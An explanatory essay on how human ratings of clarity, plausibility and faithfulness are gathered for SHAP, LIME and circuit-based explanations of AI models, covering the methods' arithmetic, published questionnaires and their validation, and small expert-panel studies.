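# How people rate the clarity of SHAP, LIME and circuit explanations of AI models, and what the ratings show

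## What is being rated: input scores, circuits and three meanings of a good explanation

Explainable AI is the field that studies how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Engineers choose a model's structure and training procedure, but the procedure sets the thousands or billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can find the reason for a refused loan or a cancer warning by reading those numbers. Explanation methods add something a person can read, such as a short list of scored inputs, a coloured text or a diagram. To find out whether people understand these additions, researchers often ask them to answer on a rating scale. Interpreting the ratings requires knowing what the raters were shown.

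SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which give each of a model's inputs a score for its contribution to one prediction. If a model estimates heart risk from age, weight and blood pressure, the reader gets one number for each. In circuit analysis, researchers look inside a neural network for a small set of connected parts that together carry out some behaviour, and they offer those parts and their connections as the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of work, says that input attribution is for finding out which inputs mattered, while mechanistic analysis is for finding out how the model turned them into an output. The techniques have more in common than the finished displays suggest. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers in both areas change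 something and measure the effect on the output, compute gradients, and replace a complicated function with a linear one.

### SHAP

A risk model with two inputs, A and B, might output 0.20 with neither input, 0.35 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone, and 0.60 with both. Together the inputs raise the output by 0.40, and an explanation has to divide that rise between them. This is hard because A's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. A adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after B, because the inputs' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

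SHAP averages what each input adds over the possible orders. A adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its score is (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225. B adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, so its score is 0.175. The two scores add up to 0.40.

The rule comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players, and the resulting shares are known as Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it. For a model with M inputs, the score of input i is

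φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in the model's output f when i is added to the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half, which gives the averages above.

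Lundberg and Lee justify this choice by proving that, among explanations that give each input one score and add the scores up, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions. First, the scores plus a starting value must equal the model's output. Second, an absent input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score must not fall.

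The proof does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run with a blank, so SHAP averages the model's output over values that the missing inputs might take. The software usually treats the inputs as independent, which can produce records that no real person has, such as a child's age with an adult's weight. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, list strongly correlated inputs as a weakness of both SHAP and LIME. They also note that models of similar accuracy on the same data can yield quite different rankings of inputs. The difference in rankings need not be a fault in the method, since two models can reach the same accuracy by using the inputs differently. Exact SHAP scores also require a lot of computation, because twenty inputs form more than a million groups. Most SHAP software therefore estimates the scores from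 a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

Readers see the scores without this arithmetic, usually in a bar chart with one bar per input, longest first. One colour marks inputs that raised the output and another marks inputs that lowered it. A waterfall plot shows the same scores as successive steps from the base value. In the example, it starts at 0.20, rises to 0.425 with A, and reaches 0.60 with B.

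### LIME

LIME, which is a year older than SHAP, was introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to a given case.

1. Describe the case in units that a person can recognise. For a text these are the words it contains, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
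2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some units switched off at random, and record the model's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, with a limit K on how many units it may use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

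In step 4, a larger K usually makes the explanation follow the original model more closely but gives the reader more to take in, so LIME's users give up some accuracy for readability. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For text, LIME colours the influential words in the document. For images, it leaves the influential patches visible and greys out the rest. Heat maps are similar, but they colour every word or region by its score.

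LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same model. Suppose, in the two-input example, that the weight of a copy halves with each input removed. The best-fitting linear model then gives A 0.25 and B 0.20. These add up to 0.45, more than the 0.40 rise they are meant to explain, because the linear model gives 0.13 with neither input and 0.58 with both, while the original model gives 0.20 and 0.60. LIME's inventors chose its weights by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee trace such mismatches to those weights. They derived other weights with which the same kind of regression returns the Shapley values. These are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the inputs, whereas LIME's weights shrink with distance from the original input.

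LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, whatever weights it gives to the parts of an input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No particular patch is responsible for the label, so no selection of patches can explain it.

People will often find it hard to tell whether SHAP or LIME produced an explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) showed professional fraud analysts the six highest-scoring inputs for each card transaction, coloured green if they pushed the score towards "legitimate" and red if they pushed it towards "fraud". The format was the same for both methods. Comparing ratings of SHAP and LIME in such a format means comparing lists of six items that differ in content and perhaps in order.

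### Circuits and activation patching

Most work on circuits concerns language models. Such a model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Its attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and layers of artificial neurons between these heads process the information at each position.

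*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph of such parts and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. It studies GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper attributes most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the last heads away from the repeated name, and the last heads copy the remaining name. This explanation is simple, but it took a long series of experiments to find.

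The main tool in those experiments, and in much of the later literature, is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three runs of the model. In the clean run the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activity of every part. In the corrupted run "The Colosseum" takes the tower's place. In the patched run the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activity of one part with the stored activity from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards Paris, that part carried some of the information that mattered. With the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" as the score, the size of the effect is

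recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean score is 3.0, the corrupted score is −3.0 and the patched score is −1.8, the patch moves the score by 1.2 out of a possible 6.0, so the part recovers 20% of the effect. The model still scores Rome higher, but by a smaller margin.

This percentage looks like a SHAP score but behaves differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two small examples. If the model needs two parts at once, restoring either one alone recovers nothing. If either part is enough, restoring either one recovers everything, so the two shares add up to 200%. Patching in the direction just described tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. To test whether a part is necessary, the researcher instead inserts corrupted activity into the clean run, and the two tests can identify different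 parts. In real networks, some heads also take over when a researcher disables the ones that normally do the job. The paper cites a measurement in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original head looked less important than it was.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. Comparing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Eiffel Tower reveals the parts that handle the landmark, but not those that handle any question about location, because the model uses those equally for both prompts. When Zhang and Nanda used random noise instead of a swapped landmark, a method from earlier research, the peak effect in one task was two to five times higher. A reader who sees "20%" beside a part in a diagram can't tell which of these choices produced it.

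### What a reader of a circuit explanation sees

A diagram of attention heads is of little use to somebody who does not know what each head does, and a diagram of single neurons is often worse, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how researchers moved for this reason from neurons to patterns of activity, and then to circuits that connect those patterns. The usual tool for finding the patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activity of one layer from a long list of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, report that the list is often at least 32 times as long as the original layer is wide. Each unit is an internal feature. To name a feature, a person or another language model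 reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a label such as "Texas". Every label in the finished diagram is therefore an interpretation, unlike in SHAP, where the labels are usually the column headings of the data.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features involved in a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, replaces the neuron layers of a language model with a more readable network. This network is built from transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that reproduce what a layer does to its input. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the possible outputs and the error, which is whatever the replacement network does not reproduce. An arrow's strength is the activity of the node it leaves times the weight of the connection. The strengths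 of the arrows into an internal feature add up to the total input that determines its activity, so the scores are additive, as in SHAP.

The full graph is far too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can still remain, so they then group similar nodes by hand. The best-known result is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), where the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the published diagram, which has a few boxes, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths meet at "say Austin". To check the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features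 for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A "circuit explanation" can mean either a diagram with a few boxes, which needs almost no training to follow, or the interactive tool used to make it, which Hanna and colleagues have made available for open models. The tool's screen has four panes: the whole pruned graph, the strongest connections of the selected node, the text passages that activate that node, and a workspace for assembling and labeling a smaller diagram. Lindsey and colleagues write that the interface takes some time to master, and they call their simplified diagrams subjective. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes, so a panel that rates the published diagrams is rating a selection from the best cases.

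The March 2025 graphs also took the model's attention patterns as given, so they could show what information moved between words but not why it moved. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of those patterns. This makes the graphs more complete but also gives the reader more to take in.

### Clarity, plausibility and faithfulness

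A rater who calls an explanation good may mean that it is clear, plausible or faithful. Clarity is how easy the explanation is to understand, as the reader reports or demonstrates. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what the reader already believes. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that conflating plausibility with faithfulness is harmful, and they list the original SHAP paper among the works that don't clearly separate the two. That paper presents SHAP's agreement with human intuition, measured in user studies, as an advantage of the method.

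An invented case shows how far they can separate. A hospital uses a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Under each warning stands one sentence: high risk because of fever, low blood pressure and a raised white-cell count. A physician understands it in two seconds and agrees with it, since these are textbook signs. Now suppose that the model responds to something else entirely, namely whether a colleague has already ordered a blood culture, the test doctors order when they suspect such an infection. An engineer sets temperature, pressure and cell count to normal values, and the predicted risk stays at 0.60. When the engineer deletes the order for the test, the risk drops to 0.20. The sentence came from a separate text generator that had learned from explanations written by physicians. It is clear and plausible, and as a description of the model it is false. It also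 hides the one fact the hospital most needs, which is that the warning appears only after somebody has had the same suspicion. (Whether readers notice such falsehoods is a matter for experiments with deliberately false explanations.)

A complete attribution graph may also be fairly faithful but unreadable. An explanation can be clear and faithful but implausible, and its implausibility may be the most useful thing about it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and were unrelated to religion. A rater who gave that explanation a low score because it made no sense would have been penalising LIME for a defect in the model.

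Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful expert cannot rate faithfulness directly. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing about the prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Their argument seems right for people who only read the explanation. It is weaker for someone who can intervene in the model, like the engineer in the hospital case, but then the evidence comes from the intervention and the person's rating adds nothing to it.

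An explanation can also help users make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve.

Faithfulness also has a narrower meaning in the circuit literature. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does. They also test for completeness (no working part is missing) and minimality (no idle part is included). Their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this kind of faithfulness behavioural because it compares only outputs. They use "explanatory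 faithfulness" only for an account whose intermediate steps match the model's, since two systems can produce the same outputs through different steps.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find a case where it misleads. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and for which kinds of input. Clarity and plausibility are also matters of degree, which is one reason all three can end up on the same five-point scale.

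### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard classification of ways to test explanations. The classification sorts studies by who takes part and what they have to do.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as the number of inputs it uses or the depth of a decision tree, without involving people. This takes little time or money and is repeatable, but its value depends on how well the stand-in reflects quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for types of model that experiments have already shown people can understand. The tests that Wang and colleagues applied to their circuit also need no human subjects, but they measure how well the circuit agrees with the model, not how easy it is to read.

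In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually without special training, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Choosing between explanations records a participant's impression. Predicting the output tests simulatability, and a participant can fail at it even after calling the explanation perfectly clear.

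In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the work the model was built for (doctors make diagnoses, for example), and researchers measure whether the explanations help them do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing this with how much explanations written by people help. They regard application-grounded evaluation as the strongest evidence, because it tests the purpose directly, and the hardest to get, because experts are few and their time is expensive.

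A questionnaire in which cardiologists rate printed SHAP charts for clarity does not fit neatly into this scheme. The cardiologists are the kind of participants that application-grounded evaluation requires, but they don't diagnose anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim do accept a shortened version of the expert's task, but rating a chart is hardly that. It is closer to choosing between two explanations, which they class as human-grounded. Amarasinghe and colleagues are stricter. To show that an explanation is useful in practice, they require a study to use the real task with its real measure of success, real data and the professionals who normally do the work, and to isolate what the explanation itself contributes. They count opinions about an explanation's quality among the shortcuts.

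## The questionnaires and the people who answer them

Researchers can have people rate an explanation with a published questionnaire or with questions they write themselves. Either way, raters usually mark how much they agree with each of a set of statements, on a five- or seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements sound similar across questionnaires, but some are about the explanation and others are about the screen that displays it, the model, or the rater's own feelings. A SHAP chart can score well on one of these and badly on another.

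### What the statements are about

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The scale has eight items, none of which contains the word "clear". The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so a rater can give a high score and still misunderstand it. The first item is "From the explanation, I understand how the tool works", with the system's name in place of "the tool". Others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete and serves the rater's goals. Two more cover whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is and whether it helps the rater judge when to trust it. A SHAP chart for one patient contains no information about the model's accuracy, so it should lose points on those two items even if it is easy to read.

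The same paper recommends an eight-item trust scale whose items are all about the tool, such as "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" and the reverse-scored "I am wary of the tool". Raters who agree with another item, that the tool will "be correct all the time", would be wrong about any real model. Both scales also appear in the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).

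Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, started from an older questionnaire about software. This was the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in 1986 and whose ten items describe a whole product, as in "I thought the system was easy to use". Their own System Causability Scale (SCS) also has ten items, but they cover a mixture of things:

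- the explanation: "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality"
- the display: "I could change the level of detail on demand"
- the data: whether they include all the known causal factors that matter
- the rater: whether the explanations fit with what he or she already knows

A physician can't change the level of detail in a printed chart. The item on causality has a different problem. SHAP and LIME scores describe what the model responded to, not what causes the disease, so a physician who agrees with that item may have misread the chart.

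Newer scales are meant to cover a whole session with an explanation tool, including follow-up questions. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) has 18 items, one of which uses the word "clear": "The information presented during the experience was clear." Other items cover trust, satisfaction and whether the experience matched the rater's expectations. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined items from the older questionnaires with new ones into a 30-item survey for people without training. Many of the items, such as "I could not figure out how the agent arrived at its suggestions", concern whether the rater could repeat the system's reasoning.

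Many papers use only one or two questions of their own. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants used a seven-point scale to rate the statement "this explanation is easy to understand" and another about whether it had enough detail. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collected questions from medical studies, such as "Was the AI system misleading or clear?" That question is about the system rather than the explanation, and it treats "misleading" as the opposite of "clear", although the invented sepsis explanation in the previous section was both.

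Researchers also reword or rename the published scales. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses Hoffman and colleagues' items as a satisfaction scale but changes the wording to refer to "the trained model" instead of the tool. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) prints seven of these items almost word for word as an "explainability scale" and credits a different framework. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) uses them to build a trust scale. Comparing results across papers therefore requires reading the items, because a scale's name is a poor guide to what it contains.

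### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives about the same result whenever nothing relevant has changed. It has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to different items go together:

α = M / (M − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s²)

M is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, and s² is the variance of the total score. With eight items that each have a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 8 and alpha is 0 if the answers to different items are unrelated. If each rater gives the same answer to all eight items, the total has a variance of 64 and alpha is 1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. Longer questionnaires reach this more easily. For example, an average correlation of 0.43 between items gives an alpha of 0.86 with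 eight items and 0.93 with eighteen.

Alpha would be very high even if raters answered every item according to how much they liked the researcher, so it can't show what the items have in common. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If raters distinguish clarity from trust, the items on clarity should form one group and those on trust another.

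Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the trust scale, reported in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. For the other scales, the table lists only tests by the scales' own inventors.

| Scale | Tested by | People | Factors | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Hoffman and colleagues | 35 judged the items, 8 rated explanations | not reported | 0.86 |
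| Trust scale | Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 | one | 0.95 |
| System Causability Scale | Holzinger and colleagues | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| XEQ | *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* | 13 judged the items, 238 rated sessions | one dominant, with four subgroups | 0.96 |
| 30-item survey | Silva and colleagues | 286 | three | 0.81 to 0.83 per factor |

The satisfaction scale has less evidence behind it than its wide use suggests. The 35 judges were attending a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and only three called themselves psychologists. They marked nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary, and Hoffman and colleagues counted both "essential" and "useful" as support. They dropped the item about irrelevant details because many judges found it confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and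 bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, with a p-value just under 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 42.75 average exceeds the 40-point maximum for eight items scored from 1 to 5, so the volunteers may have used the nine-item draft. The printed test statistic of 0.455 also doesn't fit the p-value, though 4.55 would.

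The trust scale has much better support, but for a narrower purpose. Hoffman and colleagues had only inferred its reliability from its overlap with older scales. Scharowski and colleagues tested it by showing people videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, each in a version that worked and a version that failed. The working chatbot averaged 3.55 out of 5, and the failing one, which claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, averaged 1.73. This suggests that the scale can be used to detect obvious failure. Nobody in the experiment rated an explanation, so it is still unknown whether a better explanation would score higher.

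Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the SCS but did not test it. One physician used it to rate the Framingham tool, a long-established heart risk calculator, and gave it 43 of 50 points, or 0.86. After an expert review, *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) removed one item and reworded three for an Italian version. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) makes the general complaint that the designers of the SCS and the SUS aimed for brevity more than validity.

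The SCS also has no standard for what counts as a good score. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gives 0.68 as the average response, which looks like the SUS's average of 68 out of 100. But the two scales count points differently. Answering "neutral" throughout gives 50 on the SUS but 0.60 on the SCS, because even strong disagreement earns one point on the SCS. A SUS score of 68 is equivalent to about 0.74 on the SCS, and it is an average for software, not for explanations.

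The XEQ was tested more thoroughly than most questionnaires. Thirty-five people answered it twice, four weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.76. The average score was 71 out of 90 for sessions designed to be good and 58 for sessions designed to be poor. The separation is weaker for individual raters. A statistical classifier given one person's 18 answers correctly identified which kind of session that person had seen 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

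People may not rate clarity separately from other qualities. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 online shoppers compared two explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine, and answered questions on six qualities, including understandability, satisfaction and trust. The questions for each quality were internally consistent (0.88 for understandability). But after correction for random error in the answers, understandability correlated with satisfaction at 0.99 and with trust at 0.97. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other qualities. The paper attributes the high correlations to a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports a weaker form of this pattern, in which ratings of feasibility,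 consistency, completeness and trust all correlated with overall satisfaction.

A halo effect does not always blur clarity ratings with other ratings. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) measured "explanation clarity" with items such as "The explanations were easy to understand", and these ratings were distinct from the others in the study. But the others covered less closely related matters, such as how hard it was to choose a hotel. Raters can apparently distinguish how clear an explanation is from how hard the choice is, but it is much less certain that they can distinguish a clear explanation from a pleasing one.

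### Three meanings of "clear"

A cardiologist who gives a SHAP waterfall plot two points out of five for clarity may have a problem with legibility, familiarity or agreement. The labels may be too small to read. She may be able to read the plot but never have seen one before, and not know what the base value is. Or she may understand it well and find it absurd that greater age lowers the predicted risk. A designer can fix the first problem with a larger font and the second with ten minutes of teaching. The third may be a sign that the model is wrong, and if so, changing the chart until she rates it as clearer would hide the error.

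The published scales mix these meanings. A familiar explanation scores higher on an item about fitting the explanation into one's own knowledge, and one that matches what the reader expected scores higher on the XEQ's item on expectations. The previous section called this match plausibility. It would help to ask people separately whether they can read every label, what a particular bar means, and whether they think the model should work this way. The second question has a right answer, so researchers can check the responses.

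### Who counts as an expert

An explanation's rating depends on whether it requires knowledge of the task, which domain experts have, or of the method, which machine-learning experts have. If a chart gives "ejection fraction" a score of −0.07, a cardiologist knows what the input is (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) but may not know what the number means. A data scientist may understand the number but not the input, and a patient may understand neither. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* therefore has people rate how well they understand the inputs before they see an explanation.

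In the Dallas example of a circuit explanation, the only domain knowledge readers need is that Austin is the capital of Texas. But most readers lack knowledge of internal features and of how researchers label them, and the people who have it are often those who develop the methods.

Machine-learning experts also differ from one another. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a type of model built to be readable, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Kaur also co-wrote a 2026 follow-up for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

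Novices preferred simple bar plots and called the denser displays "cluttered", "hazy" and "noisy". Experts found the bar plots "too simplistic" and preferred the dense displays, which let them draw their own conclusions. Experts also complained that they could not see how SHAP arrived at its values. These preferences come from interviews, but on a rating scale, the average score of a bar plot would depend on how many novices were on the panel.

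Experts did no better than novices on ten multiple-choice questions about the data and model. Novices got 81% right and experts 74%, though with so few people the gap could be due to chance. Both groups were about equally confident, near 6 on a seven-point scale. Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the data, while experts used it to check ideas they already had. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two told these apart correctly. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, when it showed the opposite, and felt that the next prediction agreed with it, so that person might well have called the plot clear.

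Naqvi and colleagues also had trouble finding real experts. In a first round, they received 400 responses from public forums with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews revealed that most of these people knew far less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study, so the researchers started again, recruiting through trusted networks. They also dropped a scale on which participants rated their own knowledge, because nearly everyone chose a high rating. The final "experts" were people in their twenties with good test scores, which is not what "expert" would mean in a hospital.

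In *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated the explanations in place of human users. *ProfileXAI* presents a system that turns the output of SHAP, LIME or a third method, Anchor, into text for machine-learning engineers, domain experts or non-technical users. The abstract reports that SHAP "attains the highest satisfaction", at 4.1 out of 5, and that domain experts gave 3.77. The methods section, under the heading "Satisfaction simulation", explains that the model produced these scores by answering seven of the satisfaction items for 200 cases from each of two medical datasets, under each of the three user profiles.

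No physician rated anything, and the paper leaves tests with human participants to future work. The figures show how a language model scored texts that a language model had written. They are no evidence that physicians find SHAP clearer than LIME, and the 0.2-point lead of SHAP over LIME should not count as a vote in any tally of expert opinion. (Researchers use language models as judges of circuit descriptions as well, where the same caution applies.)

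### How the procedure changes the answers

Most studies teach people to read an explanation before asking them to rate it. Silva and colleagues gave each group a short introduction to its type of explanation, since a novice might not otherwise understand a decision tree. Naqvi and colleagues provided a SHAP tutorial, and one novice found the plots "pretty easy to understand once you get the hang of it". The ratings therefore reflect both the explanation and the training, and a physician who sees the same explanation on a ward without that training may rate it differently.

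The order in which people see the methods also affects ratings. If everyone sees LIME first and SHAP second, people have had practice by the time they rate SHAP, so a careful study varies the order or gives each group only one method. The timing of the questionnaire matters too, though it is easier to overlook. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* rated ease of understanding after a test on the explanation, when they had some idea of how well they understood it. Participants in the study by Silva and colleagues saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, then filled in a trust survey and a survey about the agent's social qualities before rating the explanations. Their ratings may partly reflect how well they had scored.

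Some people agree with whatever statement they read, and some want to please the person who asks. Negatively worded items help detect automatic agreement, because a rater who agrees with everything then contradicts themselves. The SUS alternates positive and negative statements. The SCS dropped this feature, so agreeing raises the score on all ten items. The satisfaction scale lost its only negative item when the judges found it confusing. The wish to please is a particular risk when raters know the researchers. The eight volunteers who tested the satisfaction scale were students and junior researchers at the institute where Hoffman worked, though nobody measured whether this affected their answers.

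A result from Silva and colleagues suggests that ratings can be high even when people see no explanation. Their survey is scored from 30 to 210, with a midpoint of 120. The group that received suggestions without explanations averaged 158. The group with feature-importance scores, the format closest to SHAP and LIME, averaged 167, which was not a statistically significant difference. A score well above the midpoint therefore can't show that an explanation was good unless there is a comparison group.

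People with a stake in the result often choose which explanations to compare. In the fake-review study, the authors compared their own method, in which ChatGPT wrote a list of reasons, with coloured words from an existing classifier. Two of the researchers had revised the prompts until they agreed that the explanations were clear. In the sample they print, the competing explanation is a block of lower-case text without punctuation. The shoppers strongly preferred the written reasons, including for making the AI's decision-making more transparent, although the authors had designed the text to follow users' reasoning and not the classifier's. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that researchers who did not build the system should judge the quality of its explanations. It would make sense for such researchers to pick the examples and write the questions too.

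## What the numbers from a small panel can support

Papers on explanation methods often report a panel's opinions as a mean and standard deviation for each question. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) does this for five clinicians at a single institution. The clinicians rated SHAP explanations of models that estimate whether a patient's type 2 diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery, using seven items scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The item on whether the important inputs fit established clinical knowledge got the highest mean, 4.60, with a standard deviation of 0.55.

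With a panel this small, a reader can work out the individual answers. Five answers with a mean of 4.60 add up to 23, so they are either three 5s and two 4s, or four 5s and a 3. The second set has a standard deviation of 0.89, which doesn't match the published one, so the answers must be three 5s and two 4s. A reader can recover all 35 answers this way by also using the published medians.

| Item (shortened) | Mean (SD) | Answers | 95% interval for the mean |
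|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs fit clinical knowledge | 4.60 (0.55) | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 3.9 to 5.3 |
| Ranking reflects clinical importance | 4.20 (0.84) | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 3.2 to 5.2 |
| Summary plot is easy to understand without technical training | 3.60 (0.89) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| Waterfall plot clearly shows one patient's contributions | 3.80 (0.84) | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2.8 to 4.8 |
| Would trust the model with SHAP | 4.00 (0.71) | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
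| SHAP identifies risk factors that care can change | 4.40 (0.55) | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 3.7 to 5.1 |
| Would use the tool as an extra aid | 4.00 (0.71) | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.1 to 4.9 |

The summary plot's mean was 3.60 because four clinicians agreed that it was easy to understand without training and one disagreed, not because the whole panel was lukewarm. That disagreement was the only negative answer in the study. Yet two clinicians commented that the plot needed additional explanation, so at least one of them had also agreed that it was easy. An endocrinologist on the panel warned that clinicians might mistake the size of a SHAP score for the size of a clinical effect. I would put more weight on these comments than on any of the means.

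The two kinds of item that scored highest, fit with clinical knowledge and usefulness for treatment, don't measure clarity. The 4.60 was also easy to get, because the model's inputs include current blood sugar and the use of diabetes tablets, and the definition of remission depends on both, as Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge.

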